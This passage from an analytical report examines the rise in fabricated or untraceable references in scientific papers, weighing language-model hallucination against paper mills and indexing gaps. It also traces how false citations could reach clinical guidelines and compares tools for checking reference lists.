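The suggestion could still be right if search led authors to take many more references from chatbots. An author who would not have trusted the ChatGPT of 2023 with a bibliography may trust a later version that shows links. If the share of chatbot references that were invented fell from 55% to 7% while authors took 50 times as many references from chatbots, the number of invented references would still rise more than sixfold. Testing this would require yearly figures on how many references authors get from chatbots.

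There may also have been little delay to explain. The audit's published figures imply very roughly 7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2024 and 33 in 2025. Subtracting the 2023 level of 4 leaves about 3 and 29, a tenfold increase in a year. If growth had been equally fast the year before, language models would have added only about 0.3 per 10,000 in 2023, far too little to see among monthly figures that vary by chance between 2.5 and 5.5. Mid-2024 may just be when a steadily growing problem became visible. This is the simplest explanation because it does not require a particular new product to have set off the rise.

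Topaz's team could test the effect of the publication delay by plotting fabricated references against the date the journal received each paper, which would remove the delay from the data. Many journals print this date, and the archive's XML has a field for it.

### Signs of AI-assisted writing

If language models caused the rise, untraceable references should be more common where authors use the models more. To test this on arXiv, Zhao and colleagues ran 127,182 abstracts through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector that scores each passage between 0 and 1. They averaged the scores for each subfield and subtracted that subfield's average from before ChatGPT, because human writing in some fields resembles AI text.

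Subfields with more signs of AI-assisted writing had more untraceable references (correlation 0.441). Zhao and colleagues repeated the test in their supplement with a different detection method and got 0.363. Squaring these correlations shows that AI-writing scores statistically account for 19% and 13% of the differences between subfields.

Those shares are modest, but the measure is crude. An author may use a chatbot to polish the abstract but not to compile the references, or the other way round. Random errors of this kind weaken a correlation even when one thing does cause the other.

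A more serious concern is that a third factor, such as haste, could produce both AI-sounding prose and false references. Hasty authors are more likely to use a chatbot and less likely to check a bibliography. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected were untraceable, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. The moderators usually had not looked at the references, so false references evidently accompany other signs of poor work. The same concern applies to Zhao and colleagues' finding that individual papers with higher AI-writing scores had more untraceable references.

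But haste can't explain the rise over time, because there were hasty authors in 2021 too, when the share of untraceable references was stable. Chatbots may have increased the number of false references, with hasty authors more likely to publish them. Comparing papers by the same authors before and after they started using AI would help separate the effect of AI from that of haste.

The differences between broad fields also suggest that AI contributed. Zhao and colleagues found much higher rates in computer science and the social sciences, where AI-assisted writing is common. Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo estimated in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) that 2% to 6% of papers at four computing conferences in 2025 had references that were reworded or could not be traced.

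None of these correlations comes from medicine. The test on subfields and individual papers used only arXiv, which holds mostly physics, mathematics and computing papers. Nobody has yet matched the Lancet audit's affected papers with AI-writing scores. The audit's papers are free to download, so such a study would be fairly easy.

### A few bad producers or many ordinary authors

Of the 2,810 affected papers in the audit, 91% had only one or two fabricated references, which seems to rule out a few fraudulent producers as the main source. The 246 papers with three or more contained between 738 and 1,482 of the 4,046 fabricated references, or 18% to 37%. Even if all 246 had been published in 2025, removing them would leave about 1,470 affected papers that year, more than five times the number in 2023.

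The 91% is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the 11 surgical-journal papers that looked like the work of a paper mill averaged 1.4 fabricated references each, the same as the whole audit. A paper mill that uses a chatbot can evidently produce papers with as few fabricated references as those of a careless but honest author. These 11 drew suspicion because they shared authors but covered unrelated subjects.

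The audit also could not detect most of the fabricated references a paper might contain, because it checked only those with a PMID. A comparison with the count by Zhao and colleagues suggests that about 4% of fabricated references have one. At that rate, a paper with 20 fabricated references would usually have one or none that the audit could check, and about 92% of such papers that it caught would appear to have only one or two. This assumes that each reference gets a PMID independently of the others, which is not quite true, since at least 18 fabricated references had one in the paper on joining the ureters to the bowel. Even so, the calculation shows that the 91% figure alone cannot establish that most affected papers have only a few fabricated references.

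The title search by Zhao and colleagues is better evidence. They measured the rise in the share of papers with untraceable references, separately for papers with a few such references and papers with many.

| Collection | Rise in papers with up to a tenth of references untraceable | Rise in papers with half or more untraceable |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 3.6 percentage points | 0.10 points |
| bioRxiv | 1.5 points | 0.17 points |
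| SSRN | 7.4 points | 2.0 points |
| PubMed Central | 1.4 points | 0.02 points |

In PubMed Central, the increase in lightly affected papers was about 80 times the increase in papers with mostly untraceable references. Papers of the second kind are a real problem on SSRN but mostly not in biomedicine. Russinovich and colleagues found both kinds at computing conferences. Some papers had five or more bad references, and likely hallucinations also appeared in award-winning papers, which are unlikely to have come from a paper mill.

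The best evidence against language models as the cause is that fabrication rates differ between publishers. One publisher's rate was more than fourteen times that of the most selective journals. Topaz told Retraction Watch that fabrications cluster at large open-access publishers where others have also found paper mills and less rigorous peer review.

However, that figure compares one of the worst publishers with the best journals, and Zhao and colleagues found no clear pattern among the journals in between. Part of the gap may come from differences in AI use. *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang and colleagues, 2025) found relatively little AI-modified text in the *Nature* family of journals, at most 9%. Selective journals also employ more editors who might notice a false reference. The fourteenfold gap fits what paper mills would produce, but less AI use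 and better editing could also account for much of it.

### Who cites works that do not exist

Zhao and colleagues compared papers containing untraceable references with others from the same month and field. Last authors on the papers with untraceable references, usually the senior researchers, had published less before 2023 than those on the comparison papers. The difference was 27% in PubMed Central and between 62% and 73% in the three preprint collections. By 2025 the gap had largely closed, because these authors had increased their output faster than the comparison group. Their relative gain ranged from 1.3-fold in PubMed Central to 3.1-fold on SSRN.

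This fits the idea that language models caused the rise. Newcomers know the literature less well, so they are less likely to notice that a paper doesn't exist, and a chatbot helps them write more papers. Prolific authors were more likely to be picked for the comparison group, which could have exaggerated the gap. The researchers therefore tried a second comparison group with the same number of papers in the year of the false reference, and the gap before 2023 remained.

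Paper mills could produce the same pattern. A doctor who buys authorship on several papers will also have a short publication record followed by a sudden increase. Team size helps to distinguish the two explanations. Paper mills sell places in the author list, so their papers should tend to have several authors, but papers by one author or a small team had much higher rates of untraceable references than papers by large teams. A researcher working alone with a chatbot has no colleague who might ask where a reference came from.

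### Errors before and after ChatGPT

Nick Morley, a co-founder of Grounded AI, told Naddaf and Quill that the citation problems his team found in papers from 2025 differed from those it had found before language models became widespread. He considers this a sign that AI is a leading cause. The comparison would be useful evidence if the company published both sets of errors, but the feature gives no figures. The company also sells software for catching such references. Kathryn Weber-Boer of Digital Science cautioned in the same feature that human and machine errors often overlap. Morley describes the line from real to fake as "a blurry continuum" in his article for Research Information.

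Citations fabricated by language models may differ from human mistakes in how many details are wrong at once. A person usually gets one detail wrong, such as a year or a surname. Ansari examined 100 hallucinated citations from NeurIPS 2025, and according to Rao and Callison-Burch, every one had errors in several fields. Two thirds were complete fabrications. The comparison is partly circular, because GPTZero had selected these citations for looking hallucinated and would not have included a reference with one wrong digit.

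The names in the references are better evidence. Zhao and colleagues found that names in untraceable arXiv references were 22% less likely to belong to an identifiable person than names in comparable real references. But the researchers they could identify had 69% more publications and 58% more citations than the people named in the real references. If the untraceable references were mostly real works missing from databases, many would instead come from obscure journals and have little-known authors.

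The order of the names was also unusual. In many fields the last author is more senior than the first, but this pattern was 12 percentage points weaker in the untraceable references. A language model that generates likely names one after another could easily get the order wrong, whereas slow indexing would not change the order of names on real papers. A person inventing references by hand might also choose famous names and ignore seniority, so this evidence counts more against database problems than against deliberate fraud.

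Language models may also leave a more specific trace. Life.ru's *1655 статей от имени ИИ* (2026) describes a preprint in which researchers at Samsung and the University of Warsaw report that models repeatedly generate the same fictitious researchers, whose names then turn up in scholarly databases. The team found 1,655 records that credit academic works to authors who apparently don't exist, according to La Nación's *Un estudio detectó autores “fantasmas” de IA en publicaciones académicas* (2026). If these names are distinctive enough, someone could search for them in reference lists from before and after 2023. Finding them often after 2023 and almost never before would be very hard to explain without language models.

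### Weighing the rival explanations

Changes in indexing cannot explain most of the rise. Zhao and colleagues allowed for changes in which journals and conferences authors cite. They also had eight students search the internet, without AI tools, for 100 untraceable references from each collection, all from the third quarter of 2025. In all four collections, the share that the students judged nonexistent agreed with the statistical estimate within the margin of error. That margin is about 10 percentage points either way because each sample was small, but the two figures would have differed by more than that if the rise had consisted mainly of real works that databases had missed.

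Deliberate misconduct is hard to rule out for any one paper, but it does not explain the timing. Dishonest authors could always make up references, and there is no obvious reason why far more of them would have started in 2024 unless it had become easier. Topaz told 林 that AI has made it effortless, and fraud that depends on a chatbot still counts as an effect of language models.

Paper mills are the most plausible alternative explanation, and Naddaf and Quill report that the mills' share of the problem is unclear. But to produce the rise without language models, mills would have had to increase their output of invented references about twelvefold in two years. This explanation would also have to account for the increase on preprint servers, where a paper earns its buyer less credit, and at selective computing conferences. It seems much more likely that some mills started using chatbots,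 as other authors did.

The case that language models caused most of the rise is strong, although all the evidence is circumstantial. The weakest part is the 18-month delay, which has several plausible explanations, none proven. There is much less evidence on how many of the false references came from honest authors and how many from paper mills that use the same tools.

### Judging a single reference

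The trend gives a rough estimate of the chance that a language model invented a particular fabricated reference. The audit's rate rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 51.3 at the end of 2025, so the increase makes up 92% of the later figure. If language models account for all of that increase, they invented at least nine in ten of the fabricated references from late 2025. The same reasoning gives a minimum of only about four in ten for 2024, when the rate had barely started to rise. People also cited nonexistent works before ChatGPT, so a fabricated reference in an older paper is less likely to have come from a language model.

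The estimate is lower under a looser definition. Xu and colleagues also counted real works cited with badly wrong titles, and in their conference figures the rise above the earlier level accounts for less than half of the affected papers from 2025.

Nine in ten is not good enough for judging an individual author, so editors need drafts, chat records or the author's own account. In July 2026, *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, retracted a commentary on the ageing brain after its editors noticed references they could not verify. 李 and 梅 (2026) report in *谁的锅？* that the two authors admitted giving Microsoft Copilot a list of PubMed identifiers and asking it to turn them into formatted references. Most of the dozen or so references could not be found in public databases.

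The authors say they already had the identifiers of the papers they wanted to cite, and that the chatbot replaced those papers with invented ones. From the printed reference list alone, a reader would probably have guessed that they had asked a chatbot to find sources.

A single paper's problems can also have more than one cause. In May 2026, the *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted a paper whose only author, an American high-school student, had used generative AI to find and understand sources and had not checked the references. According to 李 and 梅, the journal also had evidence that someone had manipulated the peer review, but declined to give details.

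## Review articles and the route to clinical guidelines

Review articles in the Lancet audit had a fabrication rate of 16.7 per 10,000, 57% higher than the rate of 10.6 for other papers. According to The Decoder, Topaz and colleagues find this especially worrying because clinical guidelines often draw on reviews.

Accounts of the finding differ on what the two figures measure. CIDRAP calls them a fabrication rate per 10,000 papers. In the interview with 林, Topaz describes them as numbers of fabricated references, but that description doesn't fit the audit's totals.

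The 57% difference between reviews (16.7 per 10,000) and other papers (10.6 per 10,000) almost certainly compares the shares of papers with at least one fabricated reference, rather than the numbers of fabricated references. The rate for all papers is the average of the two groups' rates, weighted by the number of papers in each. Across the whole audit, 11.4 papers per 10,000 had at least one fabricated reference, which fits if about one paper in eight was a review. There were 16.4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, and for the two rates to average that, reviews would have to make up about 95% of the papers, which is absurd.

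On that reading, the audit covered roughly 310,000 reviews, of which about 520 were affected. The other 2,290 affected papers, more than four in five of the total, were not reviews. Allowing for chance variation in counts of this size, the true gap is between about 43% and 73%, so chance alone does not explain the gap.

Both rates are averages over the whole audit, including 2023, when fabrication was rare. If the gap stayed the same as the overall rate rose, about one review in 190 had a detectable fabricated reference in early 2026.

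### How much of the gap comes from longer lists

Topaz gave 林 two reasons why reviews do worse. Their reference lists are longer, so a false entry is easier to miss, and researchers use AI most often to gather and summarise literature. A longer list also has more entries that could be false.

The average paper in the audit had 51 references, including those without a PMID. That is close to the 30 to 50 per paper that Xu and colleagues say peer reviewers cannot realistically verify. The published figures give no separate average for reviews. The table shows how long their reference lists would need to be, assuming that every reference is equally likely to be fabricated, that one paper in eight is a review, and that the overall average is 51.

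| Average references per review | Average in other papers | Gap that length alone would produce |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 49 | 21% |
| 75 | 47 | 58% |
| 100 | 44 | 129% |

If reviews average 75 references, which is not many for a review, their length alone would account for the whole 57% gap. If they average 100, length alone would produce more than twice the actual gap, so a given reference in a review would be less likely to be fabricated than one in another kind of paper.

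The assumption of equal chances is doubtful, though, because fabricated references come in clusters. An author who pastes in a chatbot's suggestions without checking them may add several at once. If the main factor is whether an author does this at all, a longer reference list mostly adds false references to papers that already have some. Length would then explain little of the 57%, and heavier chatbot use by review authors would explain it better.

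The team could largely settle this with data it already has, by dividing the number of fabricated references by the number checked, separately for reviews and for other papers. Ideally it would compare papers within the same journals, because fabrications are concentrated at large open-access publishers. If those publishers also publish more reviews, some of the gap is due to where reviews appear.

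### From a study to a recommendation

A clinical guideline tells doctors which treatment to offer in a given situation. Evidence usually reaches it in stages. Researchers publish studies, and other authors summarise them in narrative reviews, choosing which ones to cite. A systematic review is stricter, because its authors set a specific question, search databases by a stated method and analyse every study that qualifies. The guideline panel reads the systematic reviews, judges how far to trust the evidence and writes its recommendations.

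Topaz told 林 that systematic reviews build on review articles, and guidelines on systematic reviews. The second claim is broadly right, but the first is misleading, because a systematic review takes its results from the original studies. Its authors may check the reference lists of earlier reviews for studies that their own search missed, but they then have to find those studies.

Suppose a surgeon writes that one way of joining the ureters to the bowel causes fewer blockages than another, and cites a trial that does not exist. Topaz told CBS News that false references often arise this way, when an author asserts a fact and then asks an AI tool for a citation. The claim may still be true, since the surgeon may have learned it in practice or from a real paper whose details they have forgotten. But a reader can't tell whether it is, and the harm the false reference does depends on where the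 sentence appears.

In an original study, a sentence citing a fabricated reference would probably be in the introduction. The results come from the study's own patients, so a false reference there does not change them. It could do more harm in the methods, because researchers decide how many patients to recruit partly from the size of the effect in earlier trials. An invented trial with a large effect could leave the new one too small to detect a real difference. Co-authors and peer reviewers are the main safeguard at this stage, but they rarely look up references.

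Mohammad Hosseini told Retraction Watch that some references effectively function as data, and that the audit did not distinguish them from less important ones. In March, he and a co-author, Resnik, published a paper that separates hallucinated citations that matter to a paper's conclusions from those that don't. The audit counts an affected trial report and an affected review as one paper each, even if the fabricated references undermine only the review's conclusions.

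A narrative review reports no new patient data, so its evidence is the works it cites. If the only trial cited for a claim is invented, the claim has no visible support. The author can write a sentence and add a reference without opening the source. A doctor may also act on the review without waiting for a guideline, which is the shortest route from a false reference to a patient and the hardest to trace.

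In a systematic review, the invented trial should drop out. It will not turn up in a PubMed search. If the review team notices it in the surgeon's reference list, they will try to get the full text and fail. They need the full text for details such as how many patients had each operation, how many later had blockages and how the researchers assigned patients to groups. Without the numbers, they have nothing to enter in the analysis. Looking for the trial will waste some of the team's time and perhaps a librarian's.

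This safeguard depends on the authors doing the work. A team in a hurry might copy a trial's results from an earlier review instead of obtaining the trial, which could let in an invented result. A team might also ask a chatbot to find the studies. *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews* (Chelli et al., 2024) tested this on 11 published systematic reviews about the rotator cuff, a group of shoulder muscles and tendons. The researchers gave three chatbots each review's criteria and compared the studies the chatbots listed with those in the original review.

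GPT-4 did best, finding 15 of the 109 included studies, but 29% of its references were hallucinated. GPT-3.5 found 13 and hallucinated 40% of its references, while Google's Bard found none and hallucinated 91%. Chelli and colleagues counted a reference as hallucinated if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong, so some of these may have been garbled versions of real papers. All three models are now obsolete, but the experiment still shows why a chatbot's memory can't replace a database search, since even the best of them missed most of the included studies.

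Checks on the studies included in a systematic review do not cover the rest of the review. In the introduction, the authors may describe how common blockages are, and in the discussion they may suggest why one technique works better. They write those passages much as they would a narrative review, and a false reference can survive there while the pooled result remains sound. The audit would count such a review as affected. Published accounts of the audit do not separate systematic from narrative reviews, so the 57% does not show how often either kind cites works that don't exist.

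Guideline panels work mostly from the tables of included studies in systematic reviews, which should not contain invented trials. This safeguard is weaker when a question has no good trials, because panels often still have to recommend something and so rely more on expert opinion and narrative accounts of the subject. Many narrow surgical questions lack good trials, and language models are also least accurate about the literature on them. If an invented study ever sways a recommendation, it will more likely be on a subject like this than on the treatment of high blood pressure.

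A guideline cannot safely rely on a narrative review's claim about blockages if the trial behind that claim is invented, but a well-run trial with one false reference in its introduction is still safe to cite. The authors argue, according to The Decoder, that a guideline citing a paper with partly fabricated sources compromises the entire evidence chain, which is too strong as a general rule.

### Fake trials in real papers

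A systematic review protects much better against an invented reference than against a published report of an invented trial. The Russian-language article *Недоказательная медицина* (Тарноруцкая, 2026) describes two such cases from anaesthesia. In one, a 2009 investigation found falsified data in at least 21 publications by Scott Reuben, a respected specialist in pain after surgery. His papers had become part of the evidence for treating that pain with anti-inflammatory drugs, so the discovery cast doubt on the treatment.

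Yoshitaka Fujii published fabricated papers for almost two decades. In 2000, other researchers noticed that the numbers of patients with headaches in his treatment groups were suspiciously similar, but there was no full inquiry until 2012. It found fabrication in 171 papers, including 125 randomised trials that were entirely made up.

Papers like these have full texts, patient numbers and results, so a careful systematic reviewer can obtain them, extract the data and pool it with data from other trials. Kirkham's *INSPECT-SR Guidance* addresses this problem with questions to ask about each trial, including whether a journal has retracted it, whether its authors registered it in time, whether they could plausibly have recruited so many patients, and whether its figures show signs of manipulation. Reviewers need a published report to answer these questions, so a trial that exists only as an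 entry in a reference list fails before they ask any of them.

### Evidence that false references have reached guidelines

Topaz said in a statement reported by HealthDay that other papers already cite some of the false citations, and that some appear in systematic reviews. The second claim could mean that a systematic review lists a nonexistent work among its own references, or that it includes a real trial whose reference list has a false entry. The latter is probably more common and usually does much less harm. The statement gives no numbers for either.

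Topaz has also said that the team's further analysis is finding fabricated citations in clinical guidelines. This would be the most direct evidence so far, but no one can judge how much it matters without the names of the guidelines, the false references and the recommendations that cite them.

It would not be surprising if the claim were true. Zhao and colleagues estimate that in August 2025, 0.27% of references in PubMed Central papers were fabricated. At that rate, a guideline with 300 references would contain an average of 0.8 fabricated ones. At the audit's rate for the end of 2025, the average would be 0.04, or one for every 25 guidelines. Guideline panels often have librarians and are presumably more careful than most authors, so the true figure may well be lower. But there are so many guidelines that keeping fabricated references out of all of them would take unusual care.

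The evidence is firmer for health-policy documents. In May 2025, the US government's "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health cited studies that did not seem to exist and misinterpreted others, according to Techdirt's *RFK Jr.’s MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Seem To Exist* (2025). Ansari mentions the corrections that followed.

In September 2026, a federal judge, Christopher Cooper, criticised the US health department over AI-generated falsehoods in a legal filing, according to Raw Story's *Judge humiliates RFK Jr. over filing loaded with AI-generated studies* (2026). Geigner's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026), which quotes the court's opinion, instead places the falsehoods in grant solicitations, the documents that invite organisations to apply for money. The grants were for programmes to prevent teenage pregnancy, so the solicitations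 could affect which services teenagers received.

There is no sign that the false references in the government document came from a journal by way of a review. More likely, whoever drafted the document took them straight from a chatbot. Neither case is a clinical guideline, but the same could happen to one, and the false references would bypass all the safeguards that apply to the studies in a systematic review. Checking its own reference list may therefore be more useful for a guideline panel than worrying about the reference lists of the papers it cites.

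### Paper-mill articles in guidelines

There is better evidence that guidelines cite real but dubious papers. *Tracing high-profile attention to questionable research* (McIntosh, 2026) followed nearly 2,000 publications from a known authorship-for-sale network. Clinical guidelines cited 12 of them (about 0.6%), policy documents cited 57 (about 3%) and patents cited 480 (about 24%).

The network called itself the Pharmakon Neuroscience Network, but no such group of scientists existed. According to Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026), papers listing it as an author's institution began to appear in 2019, often with co-authors in several countries. An earlier case study, *Beyond Retractions* (2026), describes authors in the network who cited one another and thanked a fake funder.

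More than 90% of the 278 authors McIntosh traced kept publishing after being exposed in 2022, and 23% were linked to a grant.

Systematic reviews cite such papers too. *Citation Contamination of Systematic Review Literature in the Life Sciences* compared the reference lists of systematic reviews with a database of articles that journals had retracted because they came from paper mills. It found 179 reviews that cited at least one, or 0.179% of the total, which implies that the study covered about 100,000 reviews. The share was rising, and cancer research was the worst affected field. In 61 cases, the citation came after the retraction, which a search would have shown. The true share is probably higher, because journals have not retracted every paper-mill article.

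These studies show that reviewers and panels sometimes miss untrustworthy sources, but not that a panel would cite a source it could not obtain. A paper-mill article has a database record, an abstract and a full text, and it may look normal to a reader. A guideline can also cite an article without basing a recommendation on it, and some of the 12 may have supported only a sentence of background.

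Topaz made a similar argument to 林, saying there is evidence that systematic reviews used for guidelines have included paper-mill articles. That evidence supports concern about paper mills more than about nonexistent references, though the two problems overlap when paper-mill articles have false reference lists.

Nobody has shown that a nonexistent study changed a treatment recommendation or led to a patient being harmed. Topaz told 林 that the team had not followed patients' outcomes, could not measure any harm and would not claim to have done so.

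The first point is fairly easy to investigate. Someone could collect a few hundred guidelines from 2025 and 2026, run a title search on every reference, check the failures by hand, and then see what each false reference supports. Two hundred guidelines with 300 references each would contain 60,000 references, far fewer than the audit's 97 million. A false reference behind a figure in the introduction would be embarrassing, but one cited directly under a recommendation would be the first real evidence of the harm that Topaz fears.

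Guideline developers can search for a cited paper's title in a few minutes, although HealthDay quotes Topaz as saying that a developer "has no way of knowing" that the evidence does not exist. But they have little reason to suspect a reference in a peer-reviewed paper, particularly since most of the affected papers had no correction or other notice at the time of the audit. If the false reference has spread, the search may also return results that mention it.

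### How a nonexistent work gets a database entry

Tay explains that a citation index such as Google Scholar collects papers, extracts their references and tries to match each one to a work it already holds. A work's citation count is the number of references matched to it. When Google Scholar can't match a reference, it may create a new record from the reference itself, with the label "[CITATION]" before the title. Tay suspects it does this only after several papers cite the same work. The record usually has no abstract or link to a full text, but it does have a citation count.

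These records let Google Scholar count citations to the many real works that are not online, including old books and reports that exist only in print. Tay's own blog posts have such records. But an invented work cited by a few papers can get one in the same way, and the record will look like that of an obscure but genuine report.

OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar appear to show only references that match a work in their index, so they do not create these records. But if their matching is too loose, they may attribute a citation of an invented work to a real paper with a similar title. This inflates the real paper's citation count and hides the false reference.

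Tay's main example is a nonexistent paper with 43 citations in Google Scholar. Some of the papers that cite it are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. If those dates are right, a person probably created the reference, perhaps by combining two real papers by the same authors or by misremembering a title. Tay is not sure they are, because the citing papers come from very poor sources. One way to check is to look for copies of those papers archived before late 2022.

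However it began, the reference could have reached 43 in several ways. Authors could have found the Google Scholar record and cited it, or copied the reference from another paper's list. Copying was common long before chatbots. Tay cites a 2003 estimate by Simkin and Roychowdhury that only about 20% of people who cite a paper have read it. A chatbot with web search could also have found the reference on a journal's website and presented it to a user as real.

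Tay asked ChatGPT whether the paper existed. The free version, then running GPT-5.2 Instant, answered confidently that it did. The source it gave was another journal's page that cited the same nonexistent work. The paid version sometimes identified the paper as fake because it found a social media post about it, but its answers changed with the wording of the question. So an author who asks a chatbot to check a suspicious reference may get false reassurance, and the risk grows each time another paper cites the fake work.

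Some platforms automatically link each reference in a journal or e-book to the reader's library. If the cited work is invented, the link can still open what looks like a normal catalogue record, with a button to order a copy from another library.

Zhao and colleagues have the best evidence that entries of this kind are becoming more common. They counted references that they could not trace to any real publication but that Google Scholar already listed because other papers cited them. The rate of such references has risen steeply since 2024 in PubMed Central and in all three preprint collections. Real works missing from the web can't easily explain the rise, since authors have always cited some of those.

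The rise could also happen without copying, because two authors who ask the same chatbot similar questions may independently get the same invented reference. The model picks likely names and stock phrases each time. Comparing the papers' reference lists would help distinguish the two explanations, since an author who copied one reference from a paper probably copied others too, and may have kept any typing errors in them.

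Both audits used Google Scholar as a final check, so they will tend to miss invented works that many papers cite, even though these are the most likely to mislead a reviewer or a guideline panel.

Topaz told 林 that his greatest worry for the next three to five years is a vicious circle in which new papers cite the affected ones and AI companies train new models on them. Zhao and colleagues warn of the same thing. New papers already seem to be citing affected ones. Tay doubts that a model would learn any one false reference, because it makes up such a tiny fraction of the training data. He knows of no study that has tested this, and suggests checking whether language models produce false references known to have circulated before ChatGPT more often than their frequency in the literature would predict.

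## Checking a reference list before publication

Authors and editors can do most of a reference check with free software and public databases. The software extracts the references from the manuscript, looks up any identifiers, compares each entry with the record it finds, and searches by title when there is no record. A person then checks the references that remain unresolved, first by searching the named journal's contents and finally by asking the author for a copy of the work. Any of the automated steps can make a real reference look fabricated, and some can miss a fabricated one.

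Jung and colleagues propose running these checks at submission, before peer review, and repeating them during copyediting if necessary. Repeating them is worthwhile because a chatbot can add a false reference during revision. Badalova and Mayr report that organisers of the 2026 ACL conference found citations of nonexistent works in more than 100 papers they had already accepted.

### Extracting the references

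A PDF records where each character sits on the page, not which words form a title, so a program has to infer where each reference begins and which part is which. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) measured how accurately programs do this. A parser with fixed rules extracted 85.6% of author lists correctly, and having a language model reread the text raised this to 98.2%. The best version, which also used an image of the page, extracted 98.5% of titles correctly. At that rate, a list of 50 references would still have at least one garbled title more often than not.

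Authors who use a reference manager can export their list as a BibTeX or RIS file, which keeps every detail in its own field. When Li and colleagues tested a free program called Hallucinator, it flagged 99 of 579 real references (17%) in PDFs, but only 31 of 1,023 real references (3%) in BibTeX files. The exported file may differ from the list in the manuscript, so someone has to confirm that the two match. They would have differed for the San Francisco psychologist whose false references entered the text after she had used her reference manager.

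### Identifiers and titles

Resolving a DOI or PMID is the quickest check, but a fabricated reference can pass it and a real one can fail. In the GPT-4o experiment by Linardon and colleagues, most DOIs on invented references opened real but unrelated articles. Of the 135 real references for which they could check a DOI, 51 (38%) had a wrong one. Software can also damage a correct DOI when extracting it from a paper. In İlter's audit, 29 of the dead links were preprint DOIs that the software had cut off after "10.48550/ar".

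A lookup can also fail because a server is down. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, a study of language models in orthodontics, therefore separates references that a completed search did not find from those for which the search failed. It counts a DOI as absent only when both Crossref and the DOI system's resolver return a definite "not found". Any screening program could adopt this rule.

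Searching by title is slower but works for references without identifiers. The program described in *HalluCiteChecker* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) compares only titles because authors' names are often shortened to initials or "et al.", journal names are abbreviated, and many references have no DOI, whereas the title is usually given in full. This method misses references that pair a real title with false author names, as did 17 of the 30 hallucinated references that Denny and colleagues confirmed.

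It is safer to use the identifier or title only to find a record, and then compare the authors, year and journal as well. Even specialists get these details wrong. Badalova and Mayr credit the online repository Hallucinator to G. Bianchini, while Li and colleagues credit it to Gianluca Stringhini. At least one of these names is wrong, and a title search would not reveal the error.

### Where to set the threshold

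Programs score how closely two titles agree, and someone has to choose the minimum score that counts as a match. HalluCiteChecker requires 0.9. İlter accepted 0.85 and called anything under 0.5 a phantom. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) combines several fields into a score out of 100, accepts 80 or more, and labels anything under 60 "likely hallucinated".

These numbers are not interchangeable because they come from different formulas. Leaving "levels" out of the title "Blood pressure levels before dementia" gave a score of 0.896 on the formula that Topaz's group used in its later study. İlter's formula counts the characters that must be added, removed or changed, divides by the length of the longer title, and subtracts the result from 1. Seven of 37 characters are missing, including a space, so the score is 0.81.

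Strict thresholds also miss small but important changes in long titles. The full title of the Linardon experiment has 151 characters. Changing "Mental Health" to "Dental Health" alters one of them, so the new title scores above 0.99 even though no such paper exists.

CiteTracer, a program by Li and colleagues, compares each field of a reference separately instead of relying on a single score. It has a category between real and hallucinated, called "potential", for cases such as an author listed as Kate instead of Katherine, a blog post that isn't in any scholarly database, or a page range that no database records. An editor can ask about these without suggesting that the manuscript's author invented anything.

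### From databases to the journal itself

A failed search in one database is weak evidence that a reference is fabricated. A commenter on Retraction Watch's article followed the Google Scholar links for the Lancet letter's own ten references, and two returned no match. HalluCiteChecker by default searches three collections that mostly cover computing, physics and mathematics, so a medical editor would first have to load a different collection.

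Searching for unmatched references in other sources removes many false alarms. Denny and colleagues did this for 904 unmatched references they had chosen to follow up and found title matches for all but 239.

Searching more databases also raises the chance of finding a false record, because Google Scholar creates entries from other papers' reference lists. A record should therefore count as evidence that a work exists only if it leads to something more than a citation, such as an abstract, a publisher's page or a library copy.

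Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, told Naddaf and Quill that she uses plagiarism software to look for unusual or partial matches between a manuscript's references and published bibliographies, then checks those matches by hand. The method relies on most real papers having appeared in another paper's reference list, so it will be weakest for new or rarely cited work.

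When the searches find nothing, the named journal's own archive gives the best evidence. *Nature*'s journalists made it the last step of their manual checks, and Linardon and colleagues checked the specific volume and issue. For the invented article attributed to Schleider, Abel and Weisz, a checker would open volume 18 of the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology* and look at pages 351 to 378. If another article is there and the title appears nowhere in the volume, the entry is either invented or very badly wrong.

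This can fail if the journal has no online archive, publishes in a language the editor does not read, or uses article numbers instead of pages. Regional journals were one reason the *Nature* team had to leave some cases undecided.

The last step is to ask the author for the document, or at least its first page. Asking only for a corrected reference is riskier, because the author can easily substitute a real paper with a similar title without having read it. An author who cannot produce the document has not necessarily invented it, since it may be an old report borrowed from a library, but the editor can still ask for a source that readers can find.

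### Five tools on 104 references

In July 2026, Badalova and Mayr of GESIS, a German social-science institute, published a test of five free reference-checking tools. They used 104 references from three documents and had checked each one by hand. Thirty-three had problems, including wrong authors, journals or DOIs, and works they could not trace. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

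| Tool | Problematic references found (of 33) | Recall | Good references flagged (of 71) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 97% | 36 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 94% | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 88% | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 73% | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 55% | 20 | 47% |

RefChecker missed only one problematic reference but flagged half of the good ones. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms but missed 15 problematic references. HalRef did no better than chance. Its precision was no higher than the 32% a program would get by flagging all 104 references. Its developer designed it for one conference's page layout, so these documents may have been a poor fit.

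The test is too small to rank the tools. With 33 problematic references, RefChecker's true recall could be from about 84% to nearly 100%, and its true rate of false flags from 39% to 63%. These ranges are too narrow, because 26 of the 33 came from a single document, and a program that misreads one document's layout may get dozens of its references wrong.

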